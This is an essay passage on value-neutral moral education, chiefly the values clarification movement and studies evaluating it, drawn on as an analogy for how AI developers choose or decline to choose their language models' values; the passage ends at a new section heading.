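# Value-neutral moral education and what it teaches AI developers who decline to choose their models' values

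## Teaching values without choosing them, in schools and in AI

In value-neutral moral education, teachers help pupils work out what they value without telling them which values to hold. Its best-known form, values clarification, reached American teachers in 1966 through a book by Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon. According to the research review *In Search of Effective Character Education* (1993), values clarification and a rival method, the discussion of moral dilemmas, dominated the field for the next twenty years. Promoters of both methods asked teachers not to moralize.

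Companies that build AI language models have since run into a version of the same problem, because people who disagree about a great deal ask their chatbots moral questions. A company may be tempted to keep its own values out of the product and let the model or the user decide. American schools tried something similar with children for two decades, so developers can study the results.

### The problem in the schools

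A public school takes whichever children live nearby, and in the 1960s their parents disagreed about sex, religion, race and the draft. An essayist in Education Next recalls that as pupils' backgrounds grew more diverse, it became harder to settle whose values a school should teach. The Supreme Court had struck down school prayer in 1962 and devotional Bible reading in 1963, which removed one traditional answer. Lawton (1995), in *Values Education*, looked back on a quarter-century in which many school officials tried to keep their campuses neutral on questions of right and good. Anyone who took a side risked angry calls from parents and legal bills for the district, which gave administrators another reason for caution.

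Teachers were also unsure what to do with their own moral opinions. In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, a 1971 conference talk, the Harvard psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described some who did not know whether to present them as truths, offer them as one person's opinion, or leave them out of class entirely. One experienced junior high school teacher often discussed cheating with her pupils and asked only that they be sincere. They kept concluding that cheating was all right, "even though you drive at it ten times a year." She was plainly unhappy about this, but she had granted them the right to build their own position and felt bound to accept it.

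Simon himself counted saying nothing about values among the failed methods. *Moral Education Versus Values Clarification* (Suttle, 1982) quotes his description of the laissez-faire adult, who lets children think and do what they like and trusts that everything will turn out all right. Simon observes that it usually doesn't, because young people left on their own end up in conflict and confusion. *Values and Teaching* (Harmin and Simon, 1967) traced the confusion to what children saw around them. Adults told them to be kind to the small and careful with money, while the country used force abroad, businesses polluted the air and advertisers pushed installment plans.

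A school that keeps quiet about right and wrong still has rules, punishments and a vocabulary. The Education Next essayist tells of a mother who called a radio show about her fifth-grade son, who had taken money from classmates' backpacks. His teacher asked her to say and do nothing because the school would handle it. To protect the boy's self-image, the school would speak of "uncooperative behavior" instead of stealing. It would also warn him that he wouldn't be very popular if he kept it up. This is one parent's account, retold by an advocate of firmer moral teaching, but it illustrates how a school can avoid a moral word and still teach a moral lesson, in this case that the trouble with theft is that it makes you unpopular.

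### Neutrality, moralizing, indoctrination and relativism

In a value-neutral lesson, the teacher responds to what a pupil values without approving or disapproving of it. Harmin and Simon give the example of a pupil who says they want top grades this year. Harmin and Simon suggest that the teacher ask, in a friendly way, "What's so good about top grades?" rather than smile and say "I hope you make it."

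The founders of values clarification used "moralizing" to mean directly telling pupils which values to hold, such as being kind to small children and not littering. They also applied the word to gentle pressure. In their 1966 book, quoted in Smitch's *A Historical and Logical Analysis of the Values-Clarification Movement* (1977), they tell the adult to exclude "all hints" of good, right or acceptable from a reply. They were not entirely consistent, since Harmin and Simon added in 1967 that teachers need not always conceal their own values or avoid arguing for them.

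Indoctrination means getting someone to hold a belief in a way that bypasses their judgment of the reasons for it. Kohlberg's son, then in second grade, told his father that he didn't want to be one of the bad boys, who didn't put their books back and "get yelled at." Kohlberg thought the teacher was indoctrinating her students, although she thought she was keeping the room tidy. The case also illustrates what sociologists call the hidden curriculum, the values a school conveys through its rules, exercises and manner without announcing them as lessons. A teacher can moralize without indoctrinating if she says that littering is wrong, gives her reasons and lets the class argue back. The teacher who yelled about the books may have indoctrinated her students without ever stating a moral view.

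Relativism is the view that no moral judgment is correct except relative to a person or culture. Kohlberg imagines a pupil who has absorbed this view and is caught cheating. Other people believe that cheating is wrong, the pupil says, but my own values make it right for me, so I did nothing wrong. A teacher who shares the pupil's relativism has to accept this argument. Kohlberg distinguishes relativism from the fact that people hold different values, which does not show that all those values are equally sound.

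A teacher can stay neutral without being a relativist. She may be certain that cheating is wrong but not tell her pupils so, because she thinks they keep the convictions they reach for themselves, or because she doubts that the state should pay her to overrule their parents. Whether the founders of values clarification were relativists is disputed. Smitch quotes Simon arguing in 1971 that nobody has the "right" values, so nobody can hand them down. In a later edition of their book, Raths, Harmin and Simon denied that every belief is as good as another. Ryan (1989) reports this denial in *Incoherence and Contradiction in the Values Clarification Movement* but argues that their method still leads to relativism.

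### How a language model comes to answer as it does

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her best friend shoplifted a sweater and asks whether she should report it. Lumen Learning, which supplies online course materials, has an exercise based on a similar case. In it, a security officer stops Kay and demands the name of her friend Deandra. Students describe the case to someone over sixteen and ask what Kay should do, and whether it would matter if Deandra had recently done her a big favor.

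Hardly anyone will defend the theft, so that part of the question is easy. In *Behind the Classroom Door*, a Northern Illinois University radio series apparently from the late 1960s, a panel of teacher educators disagreed about how to handle controversial issues. One would hesitate to tell a teacher to avoid taking a stand, while another wanted elementary teachers to do their best to present both sides. Yet they all took it for granted that a kindergartner who walks off with a toy car must learn about other people's property. The user is asking what you owe a friend who steals, which is much less settled.

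A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word). It writes an answer by picking a word, adding it to the text and computing again. At first its predictions are useless. The developer, meaning the company that builds the model, runs it over a very large body of human writing and checks each prediction against the word that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word. The penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was one in a hundred, and about 0.7 if it was one in two. A procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, of which there may be billions, to reduce the penalty.

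This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the question about the sweater, a base model might continue with an advice columnist's reply, a string of jeering forum comments, or four more questions in the style of a homework sheet. Nobody at the company has chosen among these, but somebody did choose the training text, and Frazier (2026) notes in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* that a lab's choice of data may alter what its model produces. A collection full of retail security manuals would make different continuations likely than one full of teenagers' message boards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Claude's Constitution* that it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, given how much human text goes into the training.

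Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by rewarding some answers over others. Developers commonly begin with example conversations for the model to imitate. Then the model produces several answers to the same question, and people, or other models in their place, judge which is better. One common method uses these judgments to fit a second program that scores each answer. The scores are fitted so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73 raters in a hundred would pick it. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

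Somebody most plainly chooses between answers at this step. One reply to the user whose friend steals might say that she should report the theft, because covering for a thief makes her part of it. Another might lay out what could happen to each of them, ask what she thinks she owes her friend, and leave the decision with her. A rater who prefers the second reply has chosen how to treat a moral question, as did the teacher who asked what was so good about top grades. If the rater calls it a tie, the comparison pushes the model in neither direction, and any leaning it already had stays about the same.

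Raters need some idea of what "better" means, and many developers now write one down in a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave and what it should value. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behavior in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A specification can also enter training more directly. Claude uses Anthropic's constitution to construct synthetic training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. A sentence in a specification about respecting people's own decisions can therefore shape the reply about the sweater even if nobody at the company thought about shoplifting.

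The last influence comes when someone uses the finished model. A business that builds a product on it can supply standing instructions, and the user can add her own. A chain of stores might tell the model to help staff report theft, while a counseling service for teenagers might tell it to listen first and give no verdicts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives OpenAI's own instructions priority, followed by those of the business and then the user's. Most of the rules are defaults that the business or the user may override. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, so a user can ask for a straight opinion. Businesses and users therefore make choices too, but only within the limits the developer sets.

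### A pupil to its developer, a teacher to its users

A model is something like a pupil to its developer, who decides what goes into it, rewards some of its answers, and could in principle try to train it without choosing its values. The same model is something like a teacher to its users. It can draw on a lot of knowledge, people bring it their troubles, and it can press a view on them or hold back. "Neutral" can therefore refer to two policies: maker neutrality, in which a developer declines to choose a model's values, and user neutrality, in which a model declines to press contested views on its users.

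A developer can have user neutrality, where the model doesn't steer users, without maker neutrality, where the developer doesn't choose the model's values. OpenAI wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to help them make their own best decisions. A model that follows this policy can tell the user that taking the sweater was theft, since almost nobody disputes that, and can explain what reporting it might involve. It will not push her to stay loyal or to report the theft. But OpenAI chose this restraint and wrote it down, just as a school board makes a choice when it orders its teachers to keep their politics to themselves.

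Conversely, a developer can adopt maker neutrality without getting user neutrality, and it would be lucky to get both. Suppose a developer that is reluctant to impose its morality tells its raters to reward clear, fluent replies and ignore any moral advice in them. The model will then tend to express whatever leanings it picked up from its training text. It may tell one user that friends don't snitch and another that her silence makes her an accomplice, each time with complete assurance. Similarly, a school board that hires teachers and gives them no guidance should expect some of them to preach.

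An argument that a chatbot should be neutral with its users is not yet an argument that its developer should decline to choose its values. Someone who resents moral lectures from a chatbot has a reason to want that neutrality, but may get it only if the developer insists on it.

The comparison with schools is imperfect in two important ways. The moderator of the Northern Illinois panel thought parents need not worry too much about a teacher whose views they disliked, because the next teacher would have different ones. With a model, there may be no next teacher. The same model answers the girl with the shoplifting friend, the friend and the store manager, so any bias it has influences all of them. The second difference is in what shapes the pupil's values. One panelist listed the influences on a child as family, friends, the local community and the larger society, and these remain when a teacher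 holds back. If a developer holds back, the model's values depend on a mass of text and whatever the rest of the training happens to reward. It is also not obvious that a model is yet someone with values of its own for the developer to respect.

Can a teacher or developer avoid choosing values, given that both have to praise, correct or reward something? And whether or not they can, what happens to pupils, models and users when they try?

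## How values clarification worked and why schools adopted it

Louis Raths, who devised values clarification, took his main ideas from the philosopher John Dewey. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey pointed out that "to value" can mean either to prize something, as a woman might prize her grandmother's ring, or to appraise it, as a jeweler would. Prizing mainly involves feeling, while appraising mainly involves thought. Dewey denied that values are mere likes and dislikes. He thought that people deciding what to want should both prize and appraise, starting with their desires and then weighing them by their likely consequences.

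Dewey also wanted children to learn ideas in a way that changed how they acted. Taffee's doctoral dissertation, *Values Clarification Ten Years Later* (1976), traces Raths's theory to these elements of prizing, appraising and acting. It is based on interviews with the founders and some of their critics.

Raths turned them into five tests in 1963. (Taffee's text gives the date as 1961, but his bibliography and his count of the years to the next version both point to 1963.) To have a value, you had to prize it, have chosen it after deliberation, keep choosing it, let it affect how you spent your time and money, and affirm it when asked. Raths gave the example of someone who holds a certain attitude toward the lower social class and acts on it, but wishes it were different. Raths would not call this attitude a value, because the person does not prize it.

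### The seven criteria

Three years later Raths and two of his students, Harmin and Simon, expanded the list to seven in their book *Values and Teaching*. The main addition was free choice. Some of the examples below come from Dabdoub (2021), in *Apuntes para una historia de la Clarificación de valores*, a Spanish history of the movement. Something is a value of yours only if you:

1. **Chose it freely.** A value is supposed to guide you when nobody in authority is watching, and the founders did not expect that of a value someone else had imposed.
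2. **Chose it from among alternatives.** If there was only one option, you didn't choose.
3. **Chose it after thinking about the consequences of each alternative.** This excludes impulses.
4. **Prize and cherish it.** People who pick the lesser of two evils are not usually glad to have it.
5. **Affirm it to others when asked.** If you are ashamed to admit to a belief, you probably don't fully value it.
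6. **Act on it.** Someone who praises democracy and never does anything about it has a democratic attitude, but not a value.
7. **Act on it repeatedly.** Going to one pottery class does not make pottery one of your values.

This definition is demanding, and Raths conceded that most people do not have many values. The founders called anything that met only some of the criteria a "value indicator", which included goals, feelings, interests and worries. *The Logic of Values Clarification* (Kazepides, 1977) describes the teacher's job as helping pupils raise their indicators to full values. None of the seven criteria concerns what the value is, so a pupil could meet all of them by valuing kindness, chess or shoplifting.

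Raths used an analogy to medicine to explain why it mattered whether children had values in this sense. People struggle to define health but mostly agree about who is sick, so he suggested looking for the symptoms of missing values. He listed eight kinds of children who showed them, including the apathetic, the flighty, the extreme conformers, the nagging dissenters and the persistent underachievers. The founders predicted that such children would become more purposeful and enthusiastic if they learned to use the valuing process, and researchers could test this. By 1975, though, Simon told Taffee that the list no longer interested him much, because he had come to think nearly everyone was confused about values.

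### Carl Rogers and the change from criteria to processes

The psychotherapist Carl Rogers had his own explanation of this confusion. In Dabdoub's summary, he held that small children know what they like and, to a large extent, what is good for them. As they grow up, they take on the values of parents, churches, schools and entertainers, often to be loved or accepted. Rogers called these "introjected" values, and his examples ranged from loving your neighbor to drinking Coca-Cola. Some of these values conflict with each other or with what people actually want, and eventually people can no longer tell what they care about. In therapy, Rogers tried to help clients recover the ability to judge from their own experience.

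Rogers also expected that people open to their experience would converge on values that served both themselves and their communities. If he was right, a teacher could withhold judgment without worrying much about which values her pupils would adopt.

Kazepides, an education professor and critic of the movement, argues that its founders owed far more to Rogers than to Dewey. Dewey wanted people to settle moral questions by rigorous inquiry and to judge the answers by their effect on social welfare, and Kazepides finds neither demand in values clarification. Kazepides seems right about what the founders left out, but the dates suggest that their criteria didn't come from Rogers. Raths was already using Dewey's ideas in 1940, and he published his five tests before Rogers set out his view of valuing in a 1964 essay.

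Rogers's influence is easier to see in the work of Howard Kirschenbaum, who learned the theory from Simon in 1964. Kirschenbaum came to think the theory neglected feelings. At summer workshops in 1968 and 1969, he, Simon and Harmin added exercises in emotional awareness, and he used an essay by Rogers to explain how they fitted with the rest.

In 1973 Kirschenbaum also objected to the word "criteria." Nobody could say how proud of a belief someone had to be or how many alternatives she had to consider, yet the word implied that a teacher could rule that a pupil's belief was not a value. Kirschenbaum thought this made the teacher "another type of moralizer," who made people feel guilty for falling short. He proposed to speak instead of seven "processes" by which people develop their values. A pupil can keep using these processes all her life, rather than being finished once she has met a set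 of criteria.

He particularly objected to public affirmation, because some donors want to give anonymously and in some countries people who announce their politics go to prison. He suggested "appropriate sharing" instead. He and Simon also put prizing before choosing, so a pupil would begin with what she wanted and then consider her options. Not all the founders agreed with him. Harmin used the word "processes" with teachers and kept "criteria" for philosophers who wanted a definition, while Raths, according to Harmin, still felt strongly that they were criteria.

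### What happened in the classroom

The oldest technique was the clarifying response. When a pupil expressed a wish or an opinion, the teacher asked a question that only the pupil could answer, accepted the reply, and moved on. Raths recommended one or two questions at a time, over no more than two or three minutes, so that the child would leave in a thoughtful mood. The 1966 book listed thirty possible responses. Simon found the technique very hard to teach. He told Taffee that some people had a flair for it and others confronted pupils with questions when the pupils needed tenderness.

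Other exercises took less skill. For a value sheet, the teacher handed out a short provocative text with questions underneath. Harmin and Simon used a news item reporting that Americans spent about 50 percent more on dog food than on baby food. Pupils with dogs had to say whether they should feel bad about this, and those without had to say whether they spent money on anything equally silly. For a thought sheet, each pupil wrote down something that had been on their mind that week, and the teacher did not grade it. One fourth-grader wrote, "I feel frightened when I win a game sometimes."

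In an exercise called the values continuum, the teacher drew a line on the board and wrote an extreme position at each end. On seat belts, one extreme was a person who would not sit in a parked car without buckling up, and the other was a person who cut the belts out with scissors. The class then thought of positions in between and placed them on the line. Harmin and Simon liked this exercise because it let a teacher introduce alternatives without appearing to favor any of them.

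In values voting, the teacher asked a series of questions beginning "How many of you...?" and pupils answered by raising their hands. *Values* (Huitt, 2004) also includes forced choices and rank orders among the standard methods. These made pupils pick between options or put them in order. In the Fall-Out Shelter Problem, for instance, a group had to decide who should get a place in a shelter too small for everyone. These exercises made affirmation public, since the whole class could see each pupil's position. Simon considered the pupil's right to pass an important safeguard.

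The following example shows how the criteria worked together. Ruth, a sixth-grader, says she wants top grades this year, and her teacher asks her questions about this over several weeks. Ruth and her answers are invented, but the questions in quotation marks are from Harmin and Simon.

| Criterion | Teacher's question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | Whose idea was this? | Partly her father's. He has promised her a bicycle for straight A's. |
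| Chosen from alternatives | "Did you think through any alternatives?" | No. On reflection, she could put most of her effort into science, which she likes. |
| Chosen after considering consequences | "Will you work at grades even if you miss a lot of play time?" | She would have to give up softball, and she doesn't think she wants to. |
| Prized | "Is that something you are proud of?" | She is proud of her science grades. An A in spelling would mostly be a relief. |
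| Affirmed | Would you tell the class? | She would tell them she likes science, but not that she wants straight A's. |
| Acted on | "Have you actually done something about that idea?" | She has built a rain gauge but has not looked at her spelling list. |
| Repeated | Do you do this often? | She has measured the rainfall every morning since September. |

By these criteria, top grades are not yet one of Ruth's values. She may not have chosen them freely, since her father offered her a bicycle for them, and she would not admit to wanting them and is not working for them. Science comes much closer to being one of her values. The teacher tells her none of this is good or bad, and if Ruth decides to give up the rain gauge and work for the grades that would earn her the bicycle, the teacher has to accept that too.

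The teacher still has some influence. Ruth now doubts the simple ambition she began with because someone she respects kept asking about it. A teacher who questioned every pupil's interest in grades but never their interest in science could steer a class without expressing an opinion.

### What the teacher could say and forbid

A sample lesson in the 1966 book, which Kazepides reprints, shows how the founders treated the teacher's own views. After the class lists several positions on honesty, including being honest only in some situations, a pupil named Ginger asks whether this means they can decide for themselves whether to be honest on tests. The teacher says no, explaining that they can decide on the value but must be honest on tests in this class or "suffer certain consequences." The teacher adds, "I personally value honesty," and replies "Not exactly" when Ginger and another pupil object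 that they are being told what to value.

So a teacher could state a value as her own and enforce a rule of conduct, as long as she left pupils free to decide what they valued. Ginger's objection is a good one, and critics later made it much more forcefully.

Raths told Taffee about other limits. He advised teachers to be wary of issues that were dividing the local community, because insisting on one such topic could lose them the chance to clarify a hundred others. He also wanted them to keep vulgarity out of class and to step in when pupils were in danger. He recalled a high school in Columbus, Ohio, where a girl died after falling from a third-floor window while other pupils were fooling around with her. Her teacher had not intervened. Raths thought the teacher should have pulled the pupils away, because clarifying the situation would not have been enough.

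Simon explained the early book's strictness partly as a reaction to what others were doing. He recalled that in 1966 nearly everyone else was telling children what to believe, and that Harmin, who wrote much of the relevant section, "bent over backwards" in the other direction. By 1975 Simon held a somewhat less extreme position.

### Why it spread

Several publishers turned down *Values and Teaching*, but it had sold more than 200,000 copies by 1976, according to Raths. *Values Clarification*, a handbook of 79 exercises that Simon, Leland Howe and Kirschenbaum published in 1972, was even more popular. Kirschenbaum put its sales at 300,000 after four years, and his website now lists more than 600,000 copies in print.

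Dabdoub writes that teachers found the method attractive because they needed no moral training to use it, they could easily get materials, and government grants provided some support. The appeal of easily available materials fits what teachers at Kirschenbaum's workshops told him, which was that their education courses had never shown them how to do anything. He could show them an exercise on Saturday that they could use on Monday.

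The founders also made it easy to fit values into ordinary subjects. In 1965 Harmin and Simon proposed that teachers plan lessons on three levels, covering facts, generalizations and the pupil's own life. A class on the Civil War might start with dates and battles, go on to why countries break apart, and end with what each pupil would be willing to fight for. This helped teachers who wanted to discuss values but felt they needed to connect the discussion to their subject.

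Training became shorter as demand grew. Until 1971 every workshop lasted a week. That spring the founders tried weekend workshops in Washington, Boston and Chicago, and by Kirschenbaum's recollection between 77 and 100 people came to each. They scheduled eight more for the fall. By 1976 Harmin was cutting some of his workshops to a single day, reasoning that people could read the rest. The method had spread beyond schools by then, and Kirschenbaum (2013) was still recommending it to counselors and therapists after it had lost popularity in schools.

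Many people bought the handbook without attending a workshop. Kirschenbaum had heard of a school where, the day after a training session, fourteen teachers had their classes do the same exercise, a list called "Twenty Things You Love to Do." The founders considered controlling who could teach the method, but decided against a franchise and instead sent out a list of recommended qualifications.

Children probably received less values clarification than one would guess from the sales figures. Harmin told Taffee that teachers seldom misused the method but often gave it up when they could not reproduce the excitement of the workshop. Kirschenbaum was proud of the sales but thought most classrooms did not encourage pupils to think for themselves. Neither man had reason to play down the movement's success, so their doubts deserve some weight.

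### What the founders thought they were doing

The interviews show four people with rather different purposes. Raths wanted to help people notice how they were living. In one of his favorite exercises, he asked a group to write down their weekend plans and put an X beside anything they couldn't wait to do. Often there were no X's, and he would ask, "Whose life are you leading?" After one session, a man went home and told his wife that he had always wanted to play a musical instrument, and she took him downtown to buy one.

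Yet Raths disliked much of what his students had done with the method. He had urged Simon and Harmin to write perhaps 25 exercises on a large subject such as race, and to approach it through work, transport, housing and religion. They preferred to write hundreds of exercises on everything, and he feared that pupils would go away saying, "Wasn't that fun!" He said he wouldn't be surprised if people came to regard the whole thing as a fad within ten years.

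Simon was moving toward personal growth, and he credited the method with changing his life, including his decisions to leave a tolerable marriage and a job at Temple University. Harmin said it had affected him only professionally and suited the way he already was. Kirschenbaum came to it straight from the civil rights movement. He liked the idea that a value had to be freely chosen and acted upon, because he had met so many people who praised liberty but did nothing when their fellow citizens were denied it.

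None of them claimed to be neutral about everything. Raths thought that giving children the freedom to say what they felt and wanted was itself "a value position of great significance," and he was annoyed with readers who had missed this. Kirschenbaum and his colleagues could tell teachers that there were no right or wrong answers, but he admitted that they had always believed, without saying so, that the method would lead to behavior they approved of.

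### Stenhouse's neutral chairman

In Britain, Lawrence Stenhouse asked teachers to be neutral in a more limited way. He led the Humanities Curriculum Project, which the Schools Council and the Nuffield Foundation set up in 1967 to help adolescents discuss controversial issues such as war, poverty and relations between the sexes. In *Safari Profiles*, MacDonald (1975), who directed the project's evaluation, puts its cost at about £250,000 and reports trials in 36 schools.

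Stenhouse's team wanted to know how a teacher in a democracy should handle questions on which people's values conflict. They decided that the work should center on discussion and that the discussion should protect differences of opinion. The teacher would be a neutral chairman who promoted no view but was responsible for the quality of the discussion. Pupils read documents from a prepared collection and helped each other interpret them. The chairman listened, summarized, introduced new evidence and kept the group from agreeing too soon.

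A pupil might say that the Allies were right to bomb German cities because it shortened the war. A teacher using values clarification might ask whether she is proud of this opinion, whether she has considered others, and what she has done about it. Stenhouse's chairman would ask what in the documents supports her claim that the bombing shortened the war, and might then hand out a document that contradicts it. Neither teacher reveals an opinion of the bombing. But the chairman holds the pupil to a standard outside herself, because she can misread a document or ignore an objection even when her view is sincere.

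Stenhouse's neutrality is a rule for running discussions of controversial issues, and it leaves the chairman free to insist on evidence and careful listening. The founders of values clarification extended neutrality to the pupils' values themselves. They asked teachers not to judge any of a pupil's values, whether about cheating or grades, and let teachers compare those values only by how pupils had arrived at them and lived by them. A developer that wants a chatbot to be neutral toward its users has to choose between the same two rules.

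Critics still attacked Stenhouse's project despite its narrower rule. MacDonald records that people on the left called it "bourgeois indoctrination," people on the right called it a "dangerous revolution," and academics accused it of ethical relativism. The last charge confuses neutrality with relativism. Schools also found the project hard to integrate, partly because they were more authoritarian than they realized.

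The project's worst trouble came over race. The team tried out materials on the subject in six schools, partly to test an earlier finding that teaching about race increases prejudice. Their results did not confirm it, and the schools wanted to continue. The Schools Council consulted the Race Relations Board, which was hostile to the project, and then blocked the materials. MacDonald does not give the Board's reasons, but asking a teacher to be neutral about race is obviously difficult. Somebody has to decide that a question is open before a teacher can be neutral on it, and most people would say that whether one race is inferior to another is not an open question.

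## What the evaluations of values clarification found

In the 1970s, doctoral students in education began testing values clarification in classrooms, and each had to decide what would count as success. A spelling program works if children spell better afterward, but a teacher who uses values clarification promises not to rank her pupils' values. An evaluator who takes that promise seriously can't call it a success when pupils come to prize honesty, or a failure when they don't.

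### What would count as success

Many evaluators looked for a change in pupils' values, even though the founders had said not to expect one. Two used the Rokeach Value Survey, which asks people to rank a ready-made list of values such as freedom and wisdom. Ruth, the invented sixth-grader who cared more about science than about straight A's, might rank the list differently after her teacher's questions, or she might find that she had cared about the same things all along. Raths would have been content with either result, so an evaluator couldn't tell from her score whether the method had worked. Vodhanel (1982), whose dissertation *The impact of adult and peer models on conforming to the values of others* also reviews the earlier studies, adds that these surveys gave pupils a fixed set of answers, although pupils using the method are supposed to describe their own values.

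Other evaluators checked whether apathetic, flighty or conforming pupils became more purposeful. This is a fairer test because it measures what Raths had predicted, but it still relies on value judgments. An evaluator who counts it as progress when a nagging dissenter quiets down is making a judgment about dissent, and the pupil may have had good reason to object.

Still others measured things that schools or public health agencies already wanted, such as self-esteem, reading scores and lower drug use. A school board would understand these outcomes, but they were often only loosely related to the method. For example, nobody had a good explanation for why clarifying children's values should improve their reading.

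### Lockwood's and Leming's reviews

In 1978 Alan Lockwood critically reviewed research on values clarification and on the discussion of moral dilemmas. James Leming published a review in 1981 that included 33 studies of values clarification, and he wrote about the subject again in 1987. According to Vodhanel's summary, the first two reviews found that the method did not change pupils' values, had mixed effects on their feelings, and possibly improved some of the behavior that Raths cared about.

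Lockwood examined each researcher's methods. Sklare reported in 1974 that high school psychology students had clearer values after ten weeks of one-hour sessions, while a second group, which did the exercises in a concentrated two weeks, showed no gain. Lockwood had little confidence in the reported gain because Sklare had used the wrong statistical tests.

Leming's *In Search of Effective Character Education* reports how often studies of values clarification found the change that researchers had predicted. The studies measured many outcomes, including self-concept, dogmatism, thinking about values and attitudes toward school. For any one outcome, seldom more than 20 percent of the studies found the predicted change. Studies of dilemma discussion found the predicted change about 80 percent of the time, though it was a small change in a single measure.

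A success rate of 20 percent is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because small studies can miss a real benefit. Suppose the exercises raised self-esteem by three-tenths of a standard deviation, enough to move a child from the middle of her class to about the 62nd percentile. A study comparing two groups of 30 pupils would find a statistically significant result only about a fifth of the time.

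Even if the exercises did nothing, about one well-run study in forty would find a significant change in the predicted direction by chance. Badly run studies would do so more often. Leming's count therefore fits either a modest benefit that small studies usually missed or no benefit and some flawed studies. Counting significant results could not distinguish between the two, though pooling the measurements might have. The evaluators had not shown whether values clarification worked, and Leming argued in 1981 that no study had adequately tested the theory.

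### The positive results and their flaws

The most encouraging results came from studies that measured outcomes close to those the founders had predicted. Olson (1974) asked ninth-graders whether they had chosen, prized and acted on their values. Pupils who had done the exercises reported doing so more than a comparison group did, and also noticed that they didn't always act on the values they chose. The exercises should produce this sort of discovery, but these pupils had just spent their lessons learning to describe themselves in these terms.

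In *An Investigation into the Use of Raths' Values Clarification Strategies* (1978), Dixon had teachers in Vancouver rate the pupils in four eighth-grade home economics classes on Raths's own scales. She took the four lowest scorers from each class and randomly assigned these sixteen pupils to eight hours of either values clarification or cooking. When teachers rated them again, the values clarification group had improved significantly on every item of the scale for valuing behavior and on 46 of the 64 items of the scale for lack of valuing behavior.

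This is a remarkable result for eight hours of conversation, and it may not be reliable. With only eight pupils in each group, one or two children who happened to have a better month could shift the averages considerably. Dixon's comparison also can't separate the effect of the exercises from the effect of the attention that came with them. Pupils who discussed football with a friendly student teacher for eight hours might have improved too.

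Covault (1973) and Guziak (1975) also got good results from teachers' ratings of fifth-graders, but Greco (1977) used Covault's scale and found no such improvement. Instead of using ratings, Wenker-Konner and two colleagues watched ten fifth-graders whom they had picked because they were disruptive or seldom took part. They sorted what the children did into 55 behaviors and recorded more participation, fewer refusals and less inappropriate behavior during values clarification. They acknowledged that an exercise consisting largely of questions about yourself invites participation. The children may therefore have participated more because they enjoyed talking, whether or not they were clarifying their values.

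Results on self-esteem and schoolwork were worse. Vodhanel considers Fitzpatrick's 1975 study the soundest of those that reported a rise in self-concept, because it had a large sample and random assignment. But Fitzpatrick worked only in Roman Catholic schools, and two other researchers who used the same measure elsewhere found no effect. Bernreuter (1980) added values clarification to science lessons for Black seventh-graders in an inner city. Sixty days after the lessons ended, these pupils had lower self-concepts than the comparison group. A few researchers reported gains in reading or biology, but more found none. One concluded that the exercises had interfered with what an achievement test measured.

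Vodhanel finds unreliable measures, unsuitable statistics and a lack of follow-up testing across this literature. These problems don't all bias the results in the same direction. A teacher who knows which pupils had the special lessons may see improvements that didn't happen, while an unreliable questionnaire can miss real ones.

### Vodhanel's experiment on conformity

Values clarification was supposed to make pupils less conforming, and Vodhanel wanted to know how far adults and other children still influenced their choices. She recruited 480 pupils from seven Los Angeles schools, 160 in each of three age groups, and gave half of them one hour of training. The trained pupils met in groups of eight boys and eight girls and did standard exercises such as values voting and "Things You Love to Do." Vodhanel led the sessions herself and encouraged pupils to express their own views rather than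 go along with the group. She held back her own judgments except to motivate pupils or keep order.

Each pupil then listened alone to a five-minute tape that described situations such as seeing a younger child shoplift or finding a girl's wallet. After each situation, a female and a male speaker said what they would do. Half the pupils were told that the speakers were teachers, and half that they were classmates. The pupils rated their agreement with nine answers on a scale of 1 to 5, for a maximum total of 45, and Vodhanel treated a high total as conformity.

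She had tried out the situations on 65 other children so she could choose plausible answers that few of them gave. Most children, for instance, said they would refuse if someone offered to sell them the answers to a science test. The voices on the tape said they would instead ask the teacher to postpone or change the test.

The table gives the average agreement in each group of 40 pupils.

| Age | Teachers' answers, trained | Teachers' answers, untrained | Classmates' answers, trained | Classmates' answers, untrained |
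|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | 35.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| 12–14 | 35.2 | 29.8 | 36.3 | 35.8 |
| 15–17 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 34.7 | 32.9 |

Untrained 12- to 14-year-olds agreed much more with answers from classmates than with answers from teachers. An hour of values clarification nearly closed the gap by raising agreement with the teachers from 29.8 to 35.2. That is about one standard deviation, a large difference for an hour's work. The training barely changed their agreement with classmates, so they had not simply become more agreeable.

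One explanation is that they had just spent an hour with a warm, attentive adult and thought better of adults afterward. Vodhanel suspected something like this, noting that an instructor who tries to be nonjudgmental may still influence children's values, and that she had been both instructor and investigator. One pupil seems to have taken something different from the session, writing that most of us "say what we want other people to hear and say."

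The result is interesting but fragile. Vodhanel tested whether children of different ages followed teachers or classmates more, and her predictions about age failed. The effect of training on the middle group emerged from follow-up comparisons. Training had little effect on how much the oldest pupils agreed with teachers, so their results don't support the finding. The youngest group agreed with teachers somewhat more after training, but the pattern was not statistically reliable.

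The test of conformity was also weak. Its internal consistency was .62, which on the usual interpretation means that more than a third of the variation in scores was noise. Vodhanel also had not established that the test measured conformity at all, which is a bigger problem because noise is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. A pupil who agrees that you should hand in a lost wallet may be deferring to a teacher or may just believe it. Vodhanel didn't ask pupils for their own answers first, so she couldn't tell whether anyone had given up a view. She acknowledged most of these problems and warned against applying the results to ordinary classrooms.

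Two earlier studies in her review suggest something similar. Godfrey (1976) found that ninth-graders who had done values clarification expressed more acceptance of other people's influence on their behavior, and Temple (1979) found that students had become more willing to accept suggestions from their peers. These findings are awkward for a method that promised independence, but listening to others is sometimes sensible, and none of these researchers distinguished pupils who had been persuaded by a good argument from those who had just given in.

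### Drug education with similar exercises

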